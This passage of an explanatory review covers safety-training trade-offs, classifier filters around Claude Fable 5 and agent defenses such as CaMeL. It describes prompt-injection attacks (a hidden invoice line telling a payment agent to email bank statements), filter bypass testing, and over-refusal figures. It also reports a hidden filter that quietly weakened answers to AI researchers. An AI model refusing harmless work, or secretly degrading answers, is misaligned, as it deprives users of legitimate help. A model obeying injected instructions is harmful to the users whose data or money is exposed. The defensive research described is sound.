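| DPO | 97.7% | 41.2% | 66.2% | 0.3% |
| DPO, averaged with the original | 73.2% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 1.3% |
| DPO on a small add-on only (LoRA) | 87.4% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| DPO with general data mixed in | 57.3% | 64.5% | 71.4% | 2.6% |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.9% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 3.1% |

Plain DPO lowered the instruction-following score by 26 points. Gradient projection recovered most of that loss and kept about 70% of the gain in resisting harmful requests. It did better than averaging on all four measures. Mixing in general data, a method similar to the InstructGPT repair, protected the model's abilities but left it hardly any safer than before on this test.

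The paper's headline figure is less informative than the separate scores because it averages percentage changes. For example, the rise from 1.90% to 3.05% on short factual questions counts as a 61% improvement.

Projection takes extra computation. In a test with imitation training, a run took 1 hour 49 minutes without protection, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data.

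The method also would not directly protect an ability, such as chemistry, that the developer didn't think to include. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the examples of helpful answers, Qwen's score on short factual questions fell from 3.33% to 1.94%. With only the examples of truthful answers, it was 3.17%.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests, so developers can reward a model for being right without giving it solutions to imitate. Cho and colleagues tested whether this kind of reasoning training makes models less safe. This reverses the usual question of whether safety training makes models less capable, but the answer matters here because s1.1 needed so much safety repair only after its reasoning training.

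Models trained to imitate worked solutions, including s1.1, gave harmful answers about 25 percentage points more often than the models they started from. For models trained with checkable rewards, the rate fell by 3 points on average, but it rose for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest set of prompts. That is still far below the 50.3% for s1.1, which started from the same model.

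Cho and colleagues explain the result with the drift-penalty formula. Training multiplies the probability of ways of answering that lead to correct results. Safety stays the same if those ways are, on average, as safe as the others. The same algebra implies that rewarding safety should leave ability unchanged if safe ways of answering are as competent as the others. But a model can often earn a safety reward by refusing, which is the least competent answer to a harmless question.

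*AlphaAlign* (2025) makes refusal checkable by having a program detect whether the model refused and compare the result with a label that marks the request as harmful or harmless. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed reward, in which GPT-4o scores whether the model's reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and whether the reply offers useful advice. The paper calls these scores verifiable, but they are a language model's judgments and can be wrong in ways that an arithmetic check can't.

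Sun, Liu and colleagues also mix in math and coding problems and use a form of gradient projection, but their method trims a safety update only when it would make reasoning worse. In the two-parameter example, raising the first parameter helps with math. If the safety step raised it, their method would keep that change, while the other method would remove it.

The method was tested on three reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model. The scores are averages of eight safety measures and five tests of math, coding and knowledge.

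| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The paper gives the largest model's original safety average as 65.8, but the model's eight scores average 60.8. The full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on a general knowledge test.

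These are small changes for such large gains in safety, but some losses don't show in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. It also refused many more harmless requests. The version in the table appears to be the one without extra training against over-refusal, since its safety scores match, and that version refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Even with the extra training, the rate was 22.3%, so the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax holds only for average reasoning scores.

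Abilities can still decline when safety training uses a checkable reward. With AlphaAlign's method, the same 7-billion-parameter model's average ability score fell from 65.5 to 60.0. Projection was not the main protection, since without it the model's score dropped only from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on the coding test.

### Safety lessons in the original training data

Developers can also begin earlier, while the model is first learning to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the training text about AI. In one version, about 1% of the text was computer-written documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high.

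In the test, the model had to choose between two actions in situations such as designing a successor. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with the added documents. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit was still present after later chat training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with them did so 9% of the time.

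In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the average score on seven tests of other abilities fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when they added the documents only near the end of training. They describe this loss as minimal, but the model that averaged 45% lost 11 points on two of the tests. One was PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, where the score fell from 66% to 55% and guessing would earn 50%. Some of these drops may be due to chance. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs.

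The safety gain also differs in kind from the one in *Safety Tax*. A model that can choose the better of two described actions may still comply with a dangerous request, so a developer would still need some of the later training that causes models to lose abilities.

### Sudden changes and lasting losses

Losses don't always grow smoothly as a developer changes a training setting. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to three older models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, at 13 values of the training setting β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model. Fourteen short probes then tested logic, arithmetic, formatting, handling of negation and resistance to false claims. A positive score means the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one.

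Only Mistral changed sharply. Its logic score was about −0.4 at both ends of the range and close to zero in the middle. It was positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but negative at 0.009. Llama's logic score stayed negative throughout, and Qwen's abilities changed gradually.

Pollanen calls the change in Mistral a phase transition, like water freezing. The rise in the middle of the range is fairly clear, but the evidence for sharp edges is weak. The scores at three neighboring settings were −0.23, +0.16 and −0.06. When Pollanen repeated the first setting with five different random starting points, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so much of this variation could be chance.

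The sweep also showed that the preference margin, DPO's own measure of progress, can mislead. The margin is how strongly the model favors the better answers in the training data. Across the 13 Llama runs, its correlation with the logic score was −0.91, so a developer who chose the version with the highest margin would probably have picked one of the worst at logic.

In a further test on Mistral, Pollanen compared two groups of models that finished training at the same setting, β = 0.01. The first group trained for 200 steps at that setting, while the second trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Over five random starting points, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second. The second group also did worse on formatting, scoring −1.02 compared with −0.76. Pollanen concludes that heavy alignment pressure can cause losses that remain after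 the pressure is lowered.

This conclusion has two problems. The detour involved twice as much training, and no comparison group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training alone might explain the loss. It is also unclear which stage applied more pressure. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to follow preferences, but in the drift-penalty formula and the usual derivation of DPO, a higher β holds the model closer to its original version. On that reading, the detour began with the gentler setting.

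The models are also old and small, and 14 probes cover few abilities. None of the probes tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the sweep doesn't show how much safety the models gained in exchange for any of these losses. If lasting losses do occur in current models, a developer who kept a copy from before the training can go back to it, but that doesn't help anyone who has only the damaged version.

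### The geometry of the trade-off

Young proposes a way to predict losses before training begins. The theory represents safety and an ability as two directions in a model's activation space, with an angle α between them. Safety training shifts the activations by at most B, a limit that represents the drift penalty. The gain in safety, ΔS, is the component of this shift in the safety direction, and the change in ability, ΔC, is the component in the ability direction.

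To find the best trade-off, put the ability direction along the horizontal axis. A shift of length B that moves ΔC horizontally can move √(B² − ΔC²) vertically. The safety direction has a horizontal part, cos α, and a vertical part, sin α. Multiplying each part of the shift by the matching part of the safety direction, and adding the results, gives the frontier:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

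The greatest possible safety gain is B, which requires moving straight along the safety direction. Ability then changes by B cos α. If the developer instead holds ability exactly constant, the safety gain is B sin α. With B = 1:

| Angle | Change in ability at full safety | Safety gain with no change in ability | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
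| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When the directions that improve safety and ability are 120° apart, safety can reach 0.87 of its maximum with no loss of ability, but full safety lowers ability by 0.5. Beyond 0.87, giving up the first 0.1 of ability adds 0.046 to safety, while giving up the last 0.1 adds only 0.006. A developer who insists on full safety could therefore cause a collapse that a slightly lower requirement would avoid. When the directions are 60° apart, the two goals don't conflict, and full safety raises ability by 0.5.

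The geometry also suggests why averaging a model with its original version may be inefficient. At 120°, averaging the fully safe model equally with the original raises safety by 0.5 and lowers ability by 0.25. A shift in a better direction would raise safety by 0.87 with no loss of ability. The Llama results, where projection beat averaging, are consistent with this explanation, but also with many others. Young concedes the same about the earlier studies the paper discusses.

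The tax rate is less useful than the frontier. For a single ability, it is the square of cos α, which measures how much the safety and ability directions overlap. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, even though safety training improves the ability at 60° and damages it at 120°. Young describes 0° as the hardest case, where any safety gain reduces ability, but according to the formula, safety and ability rise together there. Using cos α without squaring it would solve the problem.

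Young also predicts which losses will shrink as models grow. Some directions overlap only because a model has to fit many features into a limited space. If a model represents text with 4,096 numbers at each step, the squared overlap between two unrelated directions averages 1/4,096, and this average is smaller in larger models. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and would remain. Young expects the losses in arithmetic and translation to shrink, but not those in chemistry and persuasive writing, since the same knowledge of chemistry can be used to make a medicine or a poison.

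The paper tests none of these predictions. The theory also assumes that each ability corresponds to a single straight direction and that training changes the model only slightly. The second assumption may not hold for a model that loses 31 points of accuracy in ten minutes. Young cites *Safety Tax* as evidence that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning models on difficult math and science questions and did not measure other abilities.

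Researchers could run a basic test by measuring the directions for a dozen abilities, predicting which would suffer most, carrying out the safety training and comparing the predictions with the actual losses. This would not require a new theory or a very large model. Researchers would have to keep the minus signs when ranking the abilities, because a ranking by Young's tax rate could predict the largest losses for the abilities that improve most.

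## Filters that stand between the user and the model

Unlike safety training, a filter does not change a model's parameters. It only controls which requests the model may answer and which answers the user may see. A developer can therefore measure the loss of usefulness directly by running the same model with and without the filter. Anthropic has offered one model in both forms since June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

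### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic's filters are safety classifiers, which score how dangerous each request or answer looks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds one. The developers first write a constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. This document is separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behavior. For chemical weapons, the harmful kinds include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless kinds include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers of every kind listed. Software translates and rewords the examples to add variety. Finally, the developers train the classifier to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, with a pool of ordinary requests mixed in.

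Sharma and colleagues call the harmless list essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could learn to block all chemistry, much as models learn to refuse any request worded like a dangerous one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose constitution gives each harmful category its own set of harmless near misses. When the classifier makes a mistake, the developers can trace it to a category and generate more examples for it.

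Anthropic's 2025 system had two classifiers. One scored the request, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, updating the score with every word or part of a word. If either score passed a set threshold, the system blocked the request or stopped the answer.

Harmful and harmless requests get overlapping scores, because a pharmacologist's question can look just like a poisoner's. Lowering the threshold blocks every request that scores between the old value and the new one, whoever sent it. Here is what that might mean for a million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

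| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 5% | 99 | about 50,000 |

At a threshold of 0.5, about 99% of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless, even though it seems accurate, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 blocks four more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it if one of the four would have helped someone start an epidemic, but not if the worst of them would have produced a slightly better phishing email.

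Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If a classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 50 harmless requests is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench's harmless prompts. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The reverse method is to set a safety requirement and choose the most useful version that meets it.

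Systems that stop similar shares of dangerous requests can differ widely in how many harmless ones they stop. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to work with 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences more than five times as often.

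Error rates can also vary with the kind of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tracks false positives separately for short requests, multi-turn conversations, and long inputs.

### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's prototype filter refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Testers who tried to get past it submitted 113 reports, but none of these testers got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The refusal rate would have been a capability collapse for most users, and Sharma and colleagues, who had put safety first, called it impractically high.

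They then lengthened the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and added more varied training examples. A new version that covered only chemical weapons stopped 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. With the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

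Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the filter needs by screening traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model already computes while it answers. The probe itself adds almost no computation. If its score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can be allowed many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

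| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newest design saves a lot of computing. If the older design still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%. The new design contributed less to the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. One likely reason is that they set its threshold to refuse just 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, a much tighter limit than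 the earlier study used.

The newest design refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but it was the hardest to get past. That second result depends on a single serious weakness that testers found in about 198,000 attempts. Scientists may benefit less than other users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

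These classifiers covered a narrow range of questions about weapons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class only to selected organizations that defend important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Those organizations now received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filter.

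When one of these filters blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers instead, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference is probably tiny for a question about how cells divide, but if Opus 4.8 cannot do the task, the fallback is little better than a refusal.

The difference is large in cybersecurity. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to turn crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Fable 5 has no published score on that test. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and far behind Mythos 5 on skills such as writing attacks. When Anthropic turned off the fallback, so that blocked requests got no answer, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks.

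Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons in its earlier models, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That ability could help researchers design gene therapies or help an attacker design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

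Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News pointed out, this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with false alarms must be lower. But the figure is an average, so it could stay under 5% even if biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and triggered a fallback in every one. The rate per request is also unclear, because Anthropic did not say how long a typical session was. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.1% per request in sessions of 50 requests, and about 1% in sessions of five.

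A fallback can affect more than the request that caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a conversation stays on the weaker model, Opus, until the user switches back, and that the original request may then trigger the filter again. In 50-request sessions where nobody switched back, a filter that flagged 0.1% of requests would send about 2.5% of all requests to Opus. The filter also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so users may not know what triggered it.

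### Complaints and defenses

*Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, as saying that legitimate security prompts had triggered fallbacks considerably more often than Anthropic's 5% figure suggested. Mentions of CVEs, the catalog entries for publicly known software flaws, were a frequent cause. Khera did not give a rate. His account and Anthropic's figure could both be correct, because a security company's prompts should trigger a cybersecurity filter far more often than the average user's.

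Biology-related work had similar trouble. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported fallbacks in Anthropic's coding tool. Like Rob Patro's experience with genomics software, this is one person's report and doesn't show how common the problem was.

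Other critics thought the filters were too weak. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, told Mitchell that such safeguards fail against even the laziest attacker. If so, they mostly inconvenience honest users. Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters were stronger. In a program that paid outsiders to find weaknesses, participants worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the filters, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one during brief testing.

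In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi defended the launch by arguing that the realistic alternative to Fable was using Opus for everything, not Mythos. This is a good argument for most users, who got a stronger model in at least 95% of sessions and could still choose Opus 4.8. It is much weaker for biologists, because almost all biology requests went to Opus 4.8 anyway.

### Hidden limits on AI research

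Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which was meant to limit Fable's help without telling the user. It would apply when the system detected work on developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and made these limits visible, with blocked requests going to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, described a "huge outcry" over the policy and quoted the company's explanation that a visible filter takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. According to Anthropic, a hidden filter could target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model sooner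 with very few false positives.

Each hidden false positive could do more damage, however. A researcher who sees a fallback can try another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer might abandon a good idea or trust a bad result. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, which makes the filter harder to improve. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* similarly describes the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, and the AI research limits as the damaging part.

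### The trouble with testing a filtered model

Independent testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't measure exactly what the filters removed. They also had to decide how to score questions the filters blocked. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Counting each block as a failure lowered the model's score to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

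The difference means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions worth almost 38% of the test after Fable 5's filter had blocked them, so the filter must have blocked at least that share of the questions. Even so, Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

DeepLearning.AI concluded that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, but each of the two GPQA scores still reflects what some customers receive. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, so their users get results like the first score. Developers who connect their software to Fable 5 have to turn on the fallback themselves, and until they do, their results are more like the second.

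Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, produced less clear results. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. That difference doesn't measure the filter's effect, because the two groups contained different tasks. The reported combined score of 22.0% also doesn't fit a 35% refusal rate, which would give about 21.0%.

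Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days to help detect misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

### Suspension and a stricter filter

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. During the shutdown, most customers who needed a more capable model than Opus 4.8 could not get one from Anthropic.

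Security experts objected that defenders also needed the strongest models, and dozens signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Mozilla's experience shows what defenders might lose. Its Firefox team used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in one release, whereas its previous work with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs in another. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

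Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic developed while working with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more. Programmers who did no security work were more likely to lose access to the stronger model partway through a task.

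The direct safety benefit appears small. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. One of them, Opus 4.8, answers Fable 5's blocked requests. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic sets the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past it still can't reach the dangerous abilities. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the margin needs to be, and each increase blocks more ordinary work.

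### More biology, but not for biologists

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now help users interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology. Professional biology requests still went to the weaker Opus 5.

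Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't report how often it missed harmful requests. That rate can't be calculated from the 85% figure. If 10,000 requests had previously triggered fallbacks, ten of them harmful, and the new filter let 8,500 of them through, those 8,500 could include none of the harmful requests or all ten. Without the miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate filter, which moves the frontier outward, and how much from a looser one.

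Anthropic also counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of request, which is not how most blocked users would define the term. Blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus is not a false positive if Anthropic intends to block that kind of question. A filter can therefore have a very low error rate by this definition and still make the model useless for a whole profession.

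Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before Fable starts answering, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. It says biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Users pay separately for the fallback answer from Opus, so a biologist may pay both for a request that Fable never answered and for Opus's answer.

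### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, again as one set of weights with two levels of safeguards. By then the company was sorting cybersecurity requests into four groups, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5.1 blocks the first two for general users. It lets them look for flaws in source code but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source code.

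Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides better evidence about this change than the company gave for biology in August. The new filter blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's filter did, and it reached the top score on Anthropic's test for catching harmful cybersecurity requests. This suggests that the filter became more accurate, not just looser. But Anthropic chose the harmful examples, and a test can't reveal small weaknesses in a filter that gets the top score. Fable 5.1's filter was still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

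If the main model improves while the fallback model stays the same, users lose more from each block, justified or not, even if the filter triggers less often. That loss grew with Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 245 of the 250 Firefox trials (98.0%), up from 88.4% for Mythos 5, but Fable 5.1's blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks and didn't report separate scores.

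For some security work, the less capable Opus 5 was a better choice than Fable 5.1. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of the Firefox trials, and Anthropic recommended it to security professionals with approved access whose work would not run on Fable 5.1.

Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both forms of the model on one test of scientific computing tasks. Fable 5.2, the filtered form, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the filters made little difference there. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic published scores only for Mythos 5.2, including 85.1% on a protein design test, so readers can't tell how much the filters would lower Fable's scores in those fields.

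### Access for vetted users

A filter works only from the text of a request, but a developer can also check who its customers are. Vetting makes a looser filter safer because it lowers the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose vetted users send one harmful request per million, while the general public sends 100. In the earlier threshold example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 for vetted users would avoid blocking about 9,000 harmless requests and let through an average of 0.15 more harmful ones, compared with 15 for the general public.

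Anthropic first gave access to the Glasswing partners and later added broader programs. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers use models with fewer restrictions on biology, and the Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. In June, Penn had no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5. Approved life scientists could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September, but security professionals had to wait for the cyber program to include it. Security teams could apply for Mythos starting with version 5.2.

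Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. This lets defenders benefit from the stronger model without direct access to it.

OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Axios, only vetted security researchers, government partners and companies get unrestricted use of OpenAI's cyber-capable models. The Context (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic programs as following the same template, in which users must verify their identity to get stronger capabilities.

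Vetting has its own drawbacks. Students, independent researchers and small companies may have legitimate work but lack the credentials or time to get approval. An attacker who takes over an approved account would face weaker filters than an ordinary user. Vetting also helps only the users it approves. If two virologists do the same work and both need more than Opus 5 can offer, approving only one could end the capability collapse for that person but leave the other without a usable model.

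## Limits on what agents may do

A filter works on text, but an agent also sends emails, edits files and makes payments. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by restricting its tools, regardless of what the model writes. These restrictions mainly address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. Language models don't reliably distinguish these instructions from the user's, so the agent may follow them.

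### Three limits on one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice in their email and pay it. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the invoice, copies the amount and account number, and makes the payment. An attacker might have changed the account number on the invoice or added a hidden line telling the agent to email the user's bank statements to a stranger.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this to several kinds of access, including which tools the agent has, whom it can pay and how much, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. Data-flow rules track where each piece of information came from and restrict how the agent can use it. Human approval rules make the agent wait for a person to approve a risky step before taking it.

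| Limit | When it stops the payment | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: known suppliers only, up to $500 | The supplier is new or the bill is over $500 | The agent can't pay new suppliers or large bills |
| Data-flow rule: no account numbers from emails | The account number comes from the invoice | The user has to supply the number, even for a genuine invoice |
| Approval before every payment | Until the user agrees | The user can't leave the agent to work alone |

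Least privilege would also protect the bank statements, because an agent that only has to pay a bill doesn't need a tool for sending email. But each limit can stop a genuine payment as well as a fraudulent one.

### CaMeL: a guarantee at the cost of lost tasks

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines data-flow rules with a plan that an attacker can't rewrite. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request, but never the email, and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and extracts the two values. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a set of policies.

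The hidden line about bank statements has no effect because the program has no step for sending them. A false account number could still get into the payment, since the account number is one of the values the program takes as input. Only a policy can stop that, but a policy that blocks account numbers taken from emails also blocks the real ones.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no attack under way, the unprotected system completed 82.7% of tasks, while CaMeL with its policies enabled completed 38.0%. CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 0.2%. Other tests found similar losses, with CaMeL completing 29 of the 97 tasks in *SecureClaw* (2026) and 18 of 48 in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

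These figures are probably lower than a real user would get, at least in Hempel and colleagues' test, where nobody could approve a blocked action. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes CaMeL's low score to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible. A user could unblock the invoice task by confirming the account number, but the protection would then depend on whether the user checked it.

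Fixing the plan in advance has a drawback of its own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured it by turning the policies off. They used a version of AgentDojo in which a lead agent delegates work to specialized agents, each running CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, CaMeL without policies | Successful attacks, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
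| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks it did not refuse) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

Most failures occurred because CaMeL committed to a plan before seeing the data. If the invoice said that the supplier had moved its billing to a website, an ordinary agent could visit the site, but CaMeL could do so only if its program already included that step. Newer models lost fewer tasks, perhaps because they write programs that cover more possibilities.

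GPT-5.5's task completion fell by 13 points with CaMeL, with no measured gain in safety, because none of the 949 attacks had worked without it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, since adaptive attackers in larger contests have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's guarantee is most useful against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The guarantee also weakens when agents work together. If one agent copies an attacker's text from an email into its instructions to another, the second agent treats that text as a trusted request. A few attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini succeeded this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped every attack by sending such text through a separate channel, but this lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0%.

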